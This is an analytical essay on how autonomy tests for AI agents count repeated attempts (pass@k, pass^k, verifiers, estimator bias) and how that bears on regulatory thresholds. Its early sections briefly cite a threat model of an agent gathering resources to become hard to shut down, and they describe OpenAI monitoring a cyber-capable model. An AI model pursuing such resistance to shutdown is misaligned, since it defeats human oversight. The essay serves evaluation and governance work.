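# Repeated attempts in AI autonomy tests: pass@k, consistent success and the need for a verifier

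## What an autonomy test counts when an agent tries more than once

Autonomy tests measure how much work an AI system can complete without human help. An evaluator from the developer, a government institute or an independent organisation gives the system a set of tasks and scores the results. Companies use the scores to decide what security a model needs and whether to release it. Some proposed regulations would also tie legal duties to a system's autonomy.

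Such decisions need a single verdict, which repeated runs often fail to supply. Suppose an evaluator gives a system the same task ten times, with the same instructions and starting point, and the system completes it once. In one sense the system can do the task autonomously, but anyone who gives it the task again should expect it to fail. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asked in the notes to a March 2024 example protocol for autonomy tests whether an AI that can do a task 10% of the time is already risky. METR's answer depended on the task. Most tasks in its suite were routine, and an autonomous system would have to chain dozens of them together to gather resources and become hard to shut down. A system that fails nine times in ten at each task has almost no chance of completing the chain. For a task such as building a bioweapon, however, METR accepted that a single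 success among many parallel attempts may be the thing to look for.

### Agents, attempts and why identical runs differ

An *agent* is an AI model running in software that lets it use tools to complete a task. The model only produces text. The software, often called a scaffold, carries out the commands in that text, such as opening a file or running a program, and returns the results to the model. This cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. An *attempt* is one run of the agent on a task, from a fresh start to a final result.

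An attempt is one run from a fresh start. An agent that writes a fix, runs it, reads the error message and writes another fix has made one attempt, however many fixes it discarded. A second attempt begins when the evaluator restarts the agent with nothing carried over from the first. The number of attempts therefore depends partly on how the evaluator sets up the test. For tasks in which one success is enough, METR suggested giving the agent ten times the budget and letting it choose between parallel efforts, serial retries and one long effort. This turns ten attempts into one, and the agent must also decide which of its efforts to submit.

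Repeated runs with the same setup differ mainly because language models generate text by a random draw. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a probability for every possible choice, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, METR saw large differences in success between repeated runs of the same agent on the same prompt. METR also advised against using temperature 0 because performance seemed to drop. Runs can still differ at that setting because small rounding differences in parallel hardware can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and because tools and websites do not always respond in the same way.

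In a long task, each action changes what the agent reads next, so a small early difference can grow, whereas one different word in a paragraph of prose is usually harmless. One run might open the right configuration file and find the fault within minutes, while another opens a log, settles on a wrong explanation and uses the rest of its budget pursuing it. If a task has 50 steps and an agent has a 4.5% chance at each step of making a mistake it never recovers from, it will complete all 50 steps only about 10% of the time, even though it handles any single step correctly more than 95% of the time. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so this is a simplification, but it shows how an agent that succeeds on 1 attempt in 10 may still be fairly good at every part of the task.

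### What an autonomy line is for

An *autonomy line* is a stated level of unaided task performance above which a model falls under stricter rules. It is meant to settle which results will trigger which precautions before a company has a finished model and a launch date. According to METR, such a line might govern whether a developer may hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), use the model internally, deploy it or build an improved version. To place the line, a developer has to decide how much risk to accept, estimate how likely an agent with a given score is to cause a catastrophe, and allow for how much better the model might perform after further work.

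In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should use the law to prevent the building of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and should steer companies towards AI that remains a tool under human control. He treats a system as strongly autonomous if it can perform, "or can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks or complex actions of real-world relevance "without significant human oversight or intervention". This definition includes self-driving vehicles and financial trading bots but excludes GPT-4 and image classifiers.

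Under Aguirre's scheme, the developer of a general, expert-level model without strong autonomy would have to register its training with a national authority, and would need independent audits and an approved safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low) before deployment. If the same model were strongly autonomous, the authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began, and the safety case would have to cover, among other things, an off-switch that nobody can remove. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for harm without proof of fault, while ordinary fault-based rules would still apply to "passive" systems, which have very little ability to carry out complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement.

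Neither the definition nor the table of tiers gives a success rate or a number of attempts, so "able to perform" fits an agent that succeeds once in ten runs about as well as one that succeeds every time. The phrase "can easily be made to perform" does support counting the less reliable agent in some cases. Aguirre describes a scaffold in which one instance of a model generates several solutions to a mathematics problem and another instance checks each of them. If a simple scaffold like this makes an unreliable agent dependable, a regulator could fairly conclude that the agent can easily be made to do the task. Where no workable check exists, the scaffold doesn't help, and the agent still fails nine times in ten. The omission of success rates and attempt counts is a little surprising, since Aguirre wants numbers elsewhere. He says a guarantee of human control should consist of a probability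 and a reason to believe it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas of dangerous capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. One way a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity is by using tools to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and develop working exploits for them "without human intervention". The Critical threshold for biology uses the same phrase, describing a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat.

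OpenAI also watches what it calls Long-range Autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to realise a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". If a model has High capabilities but tests show that it cannot act autonomously, OpenAI may argue that it poses little danger of causing harm by itself. A scoring rule that makes success look rare makes this easier to argue.

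OpenAI's framework has no rule for repeated attempts either. The company sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, which are levels of performance suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold, but the framework doesn't specify whether performance means the average attempt or the best one. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence. OpenAI does commit to approximating the full capability that an adversary could extract, using the best available scaffolds, and treats any one round of testing as a lower bound. This is a reason to consider more than the first attempt, because an adversary can run the agent again, but the commitment doesn't address how the adversary would find out which run had worked.

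The framework dates from April 2025 and was still in force through the summer of 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. It also described what it did after concluding that its model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It required its strictest security for all Astra workloads and monitored every use of the model with tools. Many workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to better-protected environments, and OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first. The rule for counting attempts matters because reaching a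 threshold can have consequences this large.

### The grader and the verifier

How a test should count repeated attempts depends on the difference between a grader and a verifier, which benchmarks tend to hide. A *grader* is what the evaluator uses after the test to decide whether an attempt succeeded. A *verifier* is whatever is available in actual use to accept, reject or rank attempts, such as a proof checker, a unit test (a small program that checks one piece of code), a trained model or a person. The grader may be unavailable to both the agent and the *deployer* (the person or organisation that runs the agent and uses its results).

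A benchmark task might reuse an old bug from a calendar program, in which recurring appointments slip by a day after a leap year. When the program's maintainers fixed the bug, they also wrote tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. The benchmark's designer gives the agent the old code and the bug report but withholds those tests. The agent makes ten attempts, each producing a patch. All ten patches pass the program's older tests, as the buggy code had. The grader then runs the hidden tests, and the seventh patch passes. A scoring rule that requires only one success in ten attempts counts the task as solved.

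Suppose a maintainer uses the same agent on a new bug of the same kind. She also receives ten patches, one of them correct, but she has no hidden tests because nobody has fixed this bug before. If she picks a patch at random, she has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the correct one, which a single attempt would have given her at a tenth of the cost. She could instead write a test that reproduces the bug. That test would be a verifier, perhaps nearly as good as the benchmark's grader, and she could use it to discard the nine bad patches in seconds. Or she could act as the verifier herself and spend an afternoon reading all ten patches. The benchmark score is the same in all of these situations, so it can't show which of them a deployer will face.

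The maintainer's afternoon of reading also affects whether the agent's work counts as autonomous. Aguirre's definition and OpenAI's Critical thresholds both depend on the absence of human intervention, and METR defines autonomous systems as those that accomplish substantive tasks from end to end "without humans being the bottleneck". A maintainer who has to judge ten patches before she can use any of them is intervening, and she may well be the bottleneck. If an automated test sorts the patches instead, nobody has to intervene, so the same ten patches can be autonomous or assisted work depending on what sorts them. An agent that needs a person to sort its output can still be dangerous. OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for models that cause harm by themselves, and a malicious user may be willing to search through failures. But that danger comes from the agent assisting a person,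 and a test of autonomy should not credit the agent with the person's share of the work.

Evaluators can choose among four main criteria. Single-attempt success, or pass@1, is the probability that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, whether or not anyone could tell which one. Consistent success, written pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. In best-of-n with a learned verifier, a model trained or prompted to judge attempts selects one of n, and the agent gets credit only if that attempt is correct.

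If an agent has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its pass@10 is about 65% and its chance of consistent success over ten attempts is one in ten billion. Its best-of-10 score can fall anywhere up to 65%, depending on how reliably the verifier selects a successful attempt. If a regulator set the autonomy threshold at 50% success on this task, the agent would exceed it on pass@10 and fall far below it on single-attempt or consistent success. On best-of-10, the result would depend on the verifier.

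## How pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are defined and estimated

Pass@k comes from research on generating programs. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translated pseudocode (a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English) into C++. The most probable translation was often wrong, so the researchers gave the system a budget of trials. In each trial, it compiled one candidate program and ran it on a few public tests. At the end, it had to submit a single program, which the researchers also checked against hidden tests. They called the share of problems solved within B trials the "success rate at B".

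Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They credited Kulal and colleagues with the measure and called it pass@k. They wrote 164 short Python problems with unit tests, sampled many solutions to each from the model, and counted a problem as solved if any of k solutions passed. Kulal and colleagues' system had to choose one program using the public tests before it faced the hidden ones, whereas the Codex solutions went straight to the tests that decided the score, with no verifier to choose among them. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that pass@k amounts to letting "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests" pick the best sample.

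Pass^k (read "pass hat k"), a newer measure, is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used it in *τ-bench*, which tests agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and changes orders or bookings in a database. Yao and colleagues chose pass^k because they thought pass@k suited work such as coding, where good tests let people find one working solution among many. A customer whose booking the agent cancels by mistake doesn't benefit from other attempts in which it would have done the right thing.

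For a single task, let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives:

- pass@1 = p
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

The three metrics are equal when k is 1. If an agent sometimes solves a task and sometimes fails it, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero as k grows. For a task with a success probability p of 80%, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 32.8%. A benchmark's score on each metric is the average over its tasks.

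The value of p depends on the agent's settings as well as the task. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that pass@1 was highest at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@100 was highest at 0.8. A higher temperature produces more varied solutions, which makes it more likely that at least one is right. If an evaluator tunes the settings separately for each measure, the two scores come from different configurations, and a deployer can't get both at once.

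### Estimating the measures from a limited number of attempts

An evaluator can't observe p, only the number of successes c in n attempts. The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and record whether any succeeded, but the estimate is noisy because each task contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

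Their method is easiest to picture with cards. Write the result of each attempt on a card and deal a hand of k cards from the n. The number of possible hands is C(n, k), or "n choose k". Of these, C(n − c, k) hands contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. The estimators are the shares of hands that meet each criterion:

- estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

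If 3 of 10 attempts succeed and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs of attempts. Both attempts fail in 21 of them, so 24 pairs contain at least one success, and the pass@2 estimate is 24/45, or 53.3%. Both attempts succeed in only 3 pairs, so the pass^2 estimate is 3/45, or 6.7%.

Both estimators are unbiased, which means that if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times, her estimates would average out to the true value. Each estimator averages over subsets of k different attempts. The chance that all k attempts in a subset succeed is p^k, and averaging over subsets with the same expected value leaves that value unchanged. Chen and colleagues proved the result for pass@k by summing over every possible value of c. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive both estimators as averages over subsets of attempts. The method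 works only if n is at least k, because a subset of k different attempts can't be drawn from fewer than k attempts.

Putting the observed rate c/n into the formulas in place of p gives biased estimates when k is greater than 1. It amounts to sampling the attempts with replacement, so one successful attempt can count as two successes. Suppose p is 50% and the evaluator makes two attempts. She will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The true pass^2 is 25%. Using c/n gives 0%, 25% and 100% in the three cases, which averages 37.5%, while the unbiased estimator gives 0%, 0% and 100%, which averages 25%. The true pass@2 is 75%, but using c/n gives an average of 62.5%.

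The shortcut therefore makes pass^k too high and pass@k too low. The curve p^k bends upwards, so an observed rate that is too high by some amount adds more to the estimate than a rate too low by the same amount takes away. The curve for pass@k bends the other way. (Mathematicians call the general rule Jensen's inequality.)

The bias is largest when k is close to n. For example, if an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts and k is 8, only one of the 45 possible sets of eight attempts contains only successes, so the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or about 2.2%. The shortcut of raising the observed success rate to the power k gives 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

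The true value may be far from 2.2%. If p is 80%, the true pass^8 is 16.8%, and the shortcut happens to be exactly right in this case. But an agent with that p will sometimes get 9 or 10 successes in 10 attempts, for which the unbiased estimator gives 20% and 100% respectively. Over all possible outcomes, the unbiased estimator averages 16.8%, while the shortcut averages about 28.7%. The unbiased estimator is therefore right on average, but it varies widely for a single task when k is close to n. It becomes useful when the evaluator averages it over many tasks.

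*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an explainer, still presents the shortcut (c/n)^k as the formula for pass^k. The difference is small in its example of 70 successes in 100 attempts with k = 3, where the shortcut gives 34.3% and the unbiased estimator gives 33.9%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of business tasks called Thinkingbox, also uses the shortcut, with 20 attempts per task. At k = 20 the difference can be large. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts scores 35.8% by the shortcut and zero by the unbiased estimator.

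### What an average over tasks hides

Suppose agent A always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while agent B solves each task half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@k and pass^k scores differ when k is greater than 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@5 | 50% | 96.9% |
| Pass^5 | 50% | 3.1% |
| Tasks solved with probability of at least 20% | 50% | 100% |
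| Tasks solved with probability of at least 80% | 50% | 0% |

Retrying does not help agent A, because if it fails a task once, it will fail it every time. Retrying helps agent B a lot, provided that something can recognise the successful attempt. Real agents can also differ in this way. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both had a pass@1 of 29%, but pass^8 was 16% for GLM-5.2 and 0% for Kimi K3.

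An evaluator therefore has to calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task first and then average the results. Using the overall success rate of 50% instead would give both agents a pass@5 of 96.9%, which is badly wrong for agent A.

Pass^k also concerns repetition of the *same* task. Agent A has a pass^5 of 50%, but given five different tasks picked at random from a large benchmark, it will complete all five only 3.1% of the time, the same as agent B. That figure is the overall success rate raised to the power k, a calculation that is wrong for pass^k. The distinction matters for METR's concern about an agent that must complete dozens of routine tasks in sequence. A good pass^k does not show that the agent can do this, because the whole sequence fails if it includes even one task that the agent always fails.

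The last two rows of the table show Cover@τ, which *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ (the Greek letter tau). Plotting Cover@τ for every τ from 0 to 1 shows how success probabilities are distributed across tasks. Agent A's curve is flat at 50%. Agent B's curve stays at 100% up to τ = 0.5 and then drops to zero.

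Dragoi and colleagues prove that the other measures are summaries of this curve. Pass@1 is the area under it, and pass@k is a weighted average of its height, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) at τ. For k = 5, about 67% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.2, and for k = 100 more than 99% falls below 0.05. At large k, pass@k therefore mostly measures how many tasks the agent has any chance of solving. Dragoi and colleagues give the example of a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, a model's pass@k reached 100%, which they attribute to the small number of possible answers. Pass^k is also a weighted average of the curve's height, but with the weights reversed, so at large k it mostly measures how many tasks the agent almost never fails.

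A regulator could define an autonomy threshold in these terms, such as by requiring stricter controls for any agent that solves at least half of a set of tasks with probability 80% or more. Only agent A, not agent B, would meet that threshold. But estimating Cover@τ requires knowing p for each task fairly precisely. An agent whose true p is 75% will succeed in 8 or more of 10 attempts slightly more than half the time, and so appear to meet the 80% requirement.

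### Independence and shared errors

These formulas all assume that attempts at a task are independent and have the same probability of success. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, states alongside its results that pass^k predicts the outcome of k new attempts only if attempts are independent and identically distributed, given the task and a fixed configuration.

This assumption fails when conditions change from one batch of attempts to another but affect every attempt within a batch. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the prompt template and the cache state as examples, and proves that for a given average success rate, such shared conditions raise pass^k and lower pass@k relative to the formulas for independent attempts. An agent that misreads a task in the same way every time doesn't violate the assumption, because it has a low p on that task and the formulas still apply.

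Suppose an agent relies on a website that is down one day in four. The agent succeeds 80% of the time when the site is up and never when it is down, so its average success rate is 60%. Five independent attempts would have a 99.0% chance of at least one success and a 7.8% chance that all five succeed. If all five take place on the same day, those chances are 75.0% and 24.6%.

If an evaluator makes all her attempts in one afternoon, her estimate of pass@k will on average be too low for a deployer who retries over several weeks. The unbiased estimators can't correct this error, because the attempts contain no information about other days. As a rough guide, *UpSkill* (2026) treats k attempts whose results have a pairwise correlation of ρ as equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, ten attempts are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

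### How uncertain the scores are

Even with independent attempts, a score from one pass through a benchmark can be off by several points. The largest direct measurement for coding agents is in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which covers all 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, one of them 0. Each combination ran ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests, for 60,000 recorded attempts in total.

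Each configuration's best and worst scores across ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not help. Qwen3-32B still scored from 19.8% to 25.2% with one of the scaffolds. In a pair of its runs on the other scaffold, also at temperature 0, the text was identical for 93 tokens. The model then proposed searching for a particular piece of code in one run and checking the source code more widely in the other. It put its patch in the wrong place and failed in the first run, but solved the task in the second.

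Many published improvements are no larger than this noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of variation they saw, an evaluator needs about 9 full runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, 36 runs for 1 point, and 2 runs for 5 points.

In their data, a real agent falls between agents A and B. The model DeepSWE-preview, on the scaffold used in its training, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, as for agent B, the same pass@1 would have implied a pass@5 of 87.9% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. If it had behaved like agent A, all three figures would have been 34.4%. Across the 12 configurations, switching from pass@1 to pass@5 raised the score by up to 24.9 points, several times the run-to-run noise.

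Repeating a benchmark reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the agent's variable behaviour. The tasks are themselves a sample of the work an agent might do, and more attempts at them don't show how it would perform on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with 20 simulated tasks and 20 attempts at each. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure for performance on the wider population of tasks is 7.3 points. For an autonomy line, that wider population usually matters more than performance on a benchmark of 500 bugs that people have already fixed.

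The problem is worse for long tasks. Evaluators can easily run two hundred attempts at a short Python function, but an agent may work for hours on one task, so they often settle for five or ten attempts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) proposes a method for such small samples. It assumes that the success probabilities of a benchmark's tasks follow a smooth distribution with a flexible shape. The method fits that distribution to the observed counts, then uses it to calculate pass^k or pass@k for any k, including values larger than n.

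They tested it on mathematics and science questions with 80 recorded attempts each, using only five attempts to predict results at k = 60. The shortcut was off by an average of 13 to 15 points and the fitted distribution by 1.4 to 6.6 points, with the smallest errors on a benchmark of 3,600 questions. They still recommend the unbiased estimators when n is at least k.

Five attempts at each of a few dozen tasks give an imprecise estimate, whatever method is used. On a set of 30 competition problems, Tironi and colleagues' 95% intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an agent that scores 60% could have a true success rate above or below an autonomy threshold of 50%.

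## The argument that pass@k needs someone who can recognise success

An agent that fails nine times in ten can still have a high pass@k. The case against counting that score as autonomy has four premises:

1. An agent does a task autonomously only if the task gets done without outside help.
2. A set of k attempts, one of them good, is not a finished task until the good one is in use and the bad ones have done no harm.
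3. Putting the good attempt to use takes a verifier.
4. The evaluator's grader is not a verifier, because the deployer doesn't have it.

If all four are true, pass@k measures autonomy only where a verifier exists in actual use.

Someone who has forgotten the combination of a three-digit bicycle lock can try all 1,000 possibilities, at one every few seconds. She doesn't need to know in advance which is right, because the lock opens when she reaches it, and wrong guesses don't change the lock. Each guess has only a 0.1% chance of success, but it would be odd to say she can't open the lock. The lock acts as the verifier, so it makes sense to ask whether any of her attempts succeeds.

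The manager of an online shop has a harder problem. A fault has left her live database with orders that don't match payments, and an agent has given her ten conflicting repair scripts. One is right, but the others would change the wrong records, and some would delete entries that the right script needs. All ten run without an error message. Unlike a benchmark's grader, she has no correct database to compare the results with, so she can either pick a script at random, with a 90% chance of making things worse, or leave the fault alone.

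El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, write that a single correct output from an agent "proves nothing". They are discussing systems that people depend on repeatedly, which they compare to aircraft that people come to trust after many flights. Their claim is roughly true of the database but plainly false of the lock, because someone who only needs a lock open once doesn't need evidence of repeated success.

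### Failures that do damage

The second premise requires that the bad attempts do no harm, but the conclusion includes only the need for a verifier. A verifier that recognises success immediately doesn't help if an earlier failure has already ruined the task. For example, a cash machine shows at once whether a PIN is correct, but if the bank blocks the card after three wrong entries, a thief can try only three of the 10,000 possible codes.

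For example, suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 10% chance of damage that rules out any later success, and the agent stops when it succeeds. Success and damage are equally likely to come first, so no number of retries can raise the overall chance of success above 50%. The chance after ten attempts is 44.6%, but pass@10 is 65.1% because the evaluator resets the task after each attempt, which removes the damage. If p is the chance of success and d the chance of permanent damage on each attempt, retries can raise the overall chance to at most p / (p + d), while pass@k approaches 100% as k increases.

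Some training methods may mainly improve agents' ability to recover from mistakes, which is little use when a mistake can't be undone. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on multi-step tasks. Given identical situations, the trained model chose the better next action in only 46.8% of cases on a coding task and 42.8% on a grid-navigation game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, it chose the better action in about two-thirds of cases on both. They name financial and database operations as areas where this pattern is a risk.

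The shop manager could run the scripts on a copy of the database so that failures would do no harm. She would still have ten different results and no way to choose between them. She also needs a way to recognise the correct one, such as a bank statement listing every payment, which she could compare with each result.

### Selection by the world

The third premise, that using a good attempt requires a verifier, has a serious exception. If a fraudster has an agent write and send 10,000 different messages, each with a 0.05% chance of persuading its recipient to send money, the chance that at least one works is 99.3%. Nobody has to identify the persuasive message beforehand, because the agent sends them all and the fraudster learns which one worked when a victim pays.

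It is clearer to admit an exception to the premise than to call the victim a verifier. The victim does in effect accept one attempt, while the other recipients reject theirs. But if that counts as verifying, "verifier" covers anything that responds differently to success and failure, and the argument no longer gives an evaluator a reason to look for a tool or a person that can judge attempts. The exception applies when a deployer can release every attempt at once and a success takes effect by itself. For example, a vandal who releases several malicious programs may never learn which of them did the damage.

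The exception still depends on failures having little consequence for whoever runs the agent. If recipients report the messages and the email provider closes the account after the first hundred, the fraudster has 100 attempts and a 4.9% chance of success. Ten thousand fraudulent messages also harm the people who receive them. That doesn't stop the fraudster, but a regulator should count it as further harm.

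### Graders that deployers also have

The fourth premise is true of many benchmarks, but some deployers have the grader. In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the code, so a deployer who works this way starts with something close to a benchmark's grader. Chen and colleagues cited this practice as a reason to grade programs by tests, but added that few organisations adopt it fully.

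They also considered a tool that suggests code while a programmer types, where no tests exist and the user wants one suggestion. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. When the researchers generated 100 samples per problem and used the unit tests to choose one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the sample to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Without the tests, a user would get about a sixth of the improvement measured by pass@100.

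### Three conditions for using pass@k

These exceptions suggest replacing the single requirement of a verifier with three conditions: success can be recognised, failed attempts use few resources and can be undone, and one success is enough. Each condition can hold or fail independently of the others.

| Success recognisable | Failures cheap and reversible | One success enough | Does pass@k describe the work? | Example |
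|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bicycle lock |
| No | Yes | Yes | Only if the deployer can release every attempt and a success takes effect by itself | Mass fraud |
| Yes | No | Yes | No, it is too high | PIN with three tries |
| No | No | Yes | No | Ten repairs to a live database |
| Yes | Yes | No | For each step, but not for the whole job | Long chain of checkable tasks |

Pass@k is the wrong measure if one success isn't enough and either of the other conditions also fails. For example, an airline's booking agent has to serve every customer, and a cancelled ticket may be impossible to restore.

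METR points out that an agent with a 10% success rate has almost no chance of completing dozens of routine tasks in a row, with one attempt at each. If the agent can recognise success at each task and failed attempts have no consequences, it can retry before moving on. Its chance of finishing a chain of 30 tasks is still only about 3 in a million with up to ten attempts per task, but rises to 86% with up to 50. A low single-attempt success rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent will fail at a long chain of tasks if it can check its own progress and has a large budget.

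### When a person picks the winner

The first premise excludes outside help, such as the afternoon the maintainer spent reading patches. But if we applied it strictly, very little work would count as autonomous, since people also check what contractors and colleagues do. For example, a client who tries the key after the locksmith has left hasn't done any of the locksmith's work.

By contrast, an engineer who receives ten bridge designs, only one of them safe, has to calculate the loads on each to find the safe one, and that is a large part of designing a bridge. If the evaluator credits the agent with a finished design, the score partly reflects the engineer's expertise.

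The time a check takes roughly separates these cases. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, she will check ten on average to find a good one. If she could produce the design herself in ten hours, checking saves time only if each candidate takes less than an hour. But time alone isn't enough to separate the cases, because a specialist may take a minute to notice a flaw that a layperson would never find. An evaluator who uses pass@k should therefore record how long the check took and what the checker had to know.

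An agent's work can still be called autonomous if the deployer can check it quickly and without special skill. If the check needs expert judgment, the score measures the agent and the expert together.

### The defence from latent ability

Even if most of this is right, pass@k can best be defended as a measure for regulators, who have to decide how to treat a model before anyone knows what people will later build around it. Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are stolen. One success in a hundred attempts shows that the model can produce a complete solution. On this view, a regulator who waits for reliable success will act too late, because somebody may later build a verifier that finds such solutions or train the model to produce them regularly.

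El Filali and Bedar point out that the EU's AI Act requires some providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but doesn't define the metrics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends pass@1 for claims about deployment and pass@k for claims about capability, and warns against switching between them without saying so. A regulator who wants to measure latent ability can therefore use pass@k, provided the rule is explicitly about what a model might become able to do.

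Pass@k is the highest score that any verifier, present or future, could achieve by selecting from k attempts by the same agent, because no choice can succeed if all k attempts have failed. How close a real verifier will come to that score depends on the task. For the shop's database, building a reliable verifier might be as hard as making the repair.

The value of k also needs a limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large. A high pass@k is therefore weak evidence of latent ability unless k is a number of attempts that someone could realistically make.

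### Whether training turns rare successes into regular ones

The claim about training is empirical. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at each training problem, a program checks the answers, and the training makes the correct attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, a simple pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 10% of the time will have at least one success to learn from in 57% of cases, compared with 0.8% for a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time. The 57% and 0.8% are the two models' pass@8 scores, which is why many researchers expect pass@k to indicate what training can achieve. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes the training as aiming to "compress Pass@k performance into Pass@1".

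This route also needs a verifier, but only during training. A developer can train on problems with known answers and hope that the improvement carries over to work that nobody can check. The defence is therefore stronger where good training problems exist, even if the deployer has no verifier.

Yue and colleagues tested whether this kind of training does anything beyond making existing successes more frequent. They compared base models, which had not had the training, with trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved around 9% more of the problems at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. Yue and colleagues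 concluded that the training helped models find solutions they could already reach, but put some others out of reach. They said they used pass@k to probe the limits of reasoning and "not to assess practical utility".

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that base models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that pass@k counts these lucky answers as successes. They had another language model judge the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model they examined scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky answers by hand, though on few problems. Among the 25 hardest problems that a base model solved on a school mathematics benchmark,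 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. They also found that base models overtook trained ones at large k in coding, where passing every unit test by luck is very unlikely, so guessing is a poor explanation of those results, though it may explain some of the mathematics results.

More recent work has found other cases where training mostly made existing successes more frequent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but they were not especially hard for it, since it already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after training on 507 business tasks. The average pass rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five areas of business, while pass@20 hardly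 changed.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming notation for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen the solutions. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters had a pass@128 of 0%. Training with a pass-or-fail reward did not help, as expected. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later switched back to requiring all of them. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 training steps, then rose suddenly. The final model solved the whole family, and a regulator relying on pass@128 would have had no warning of this.

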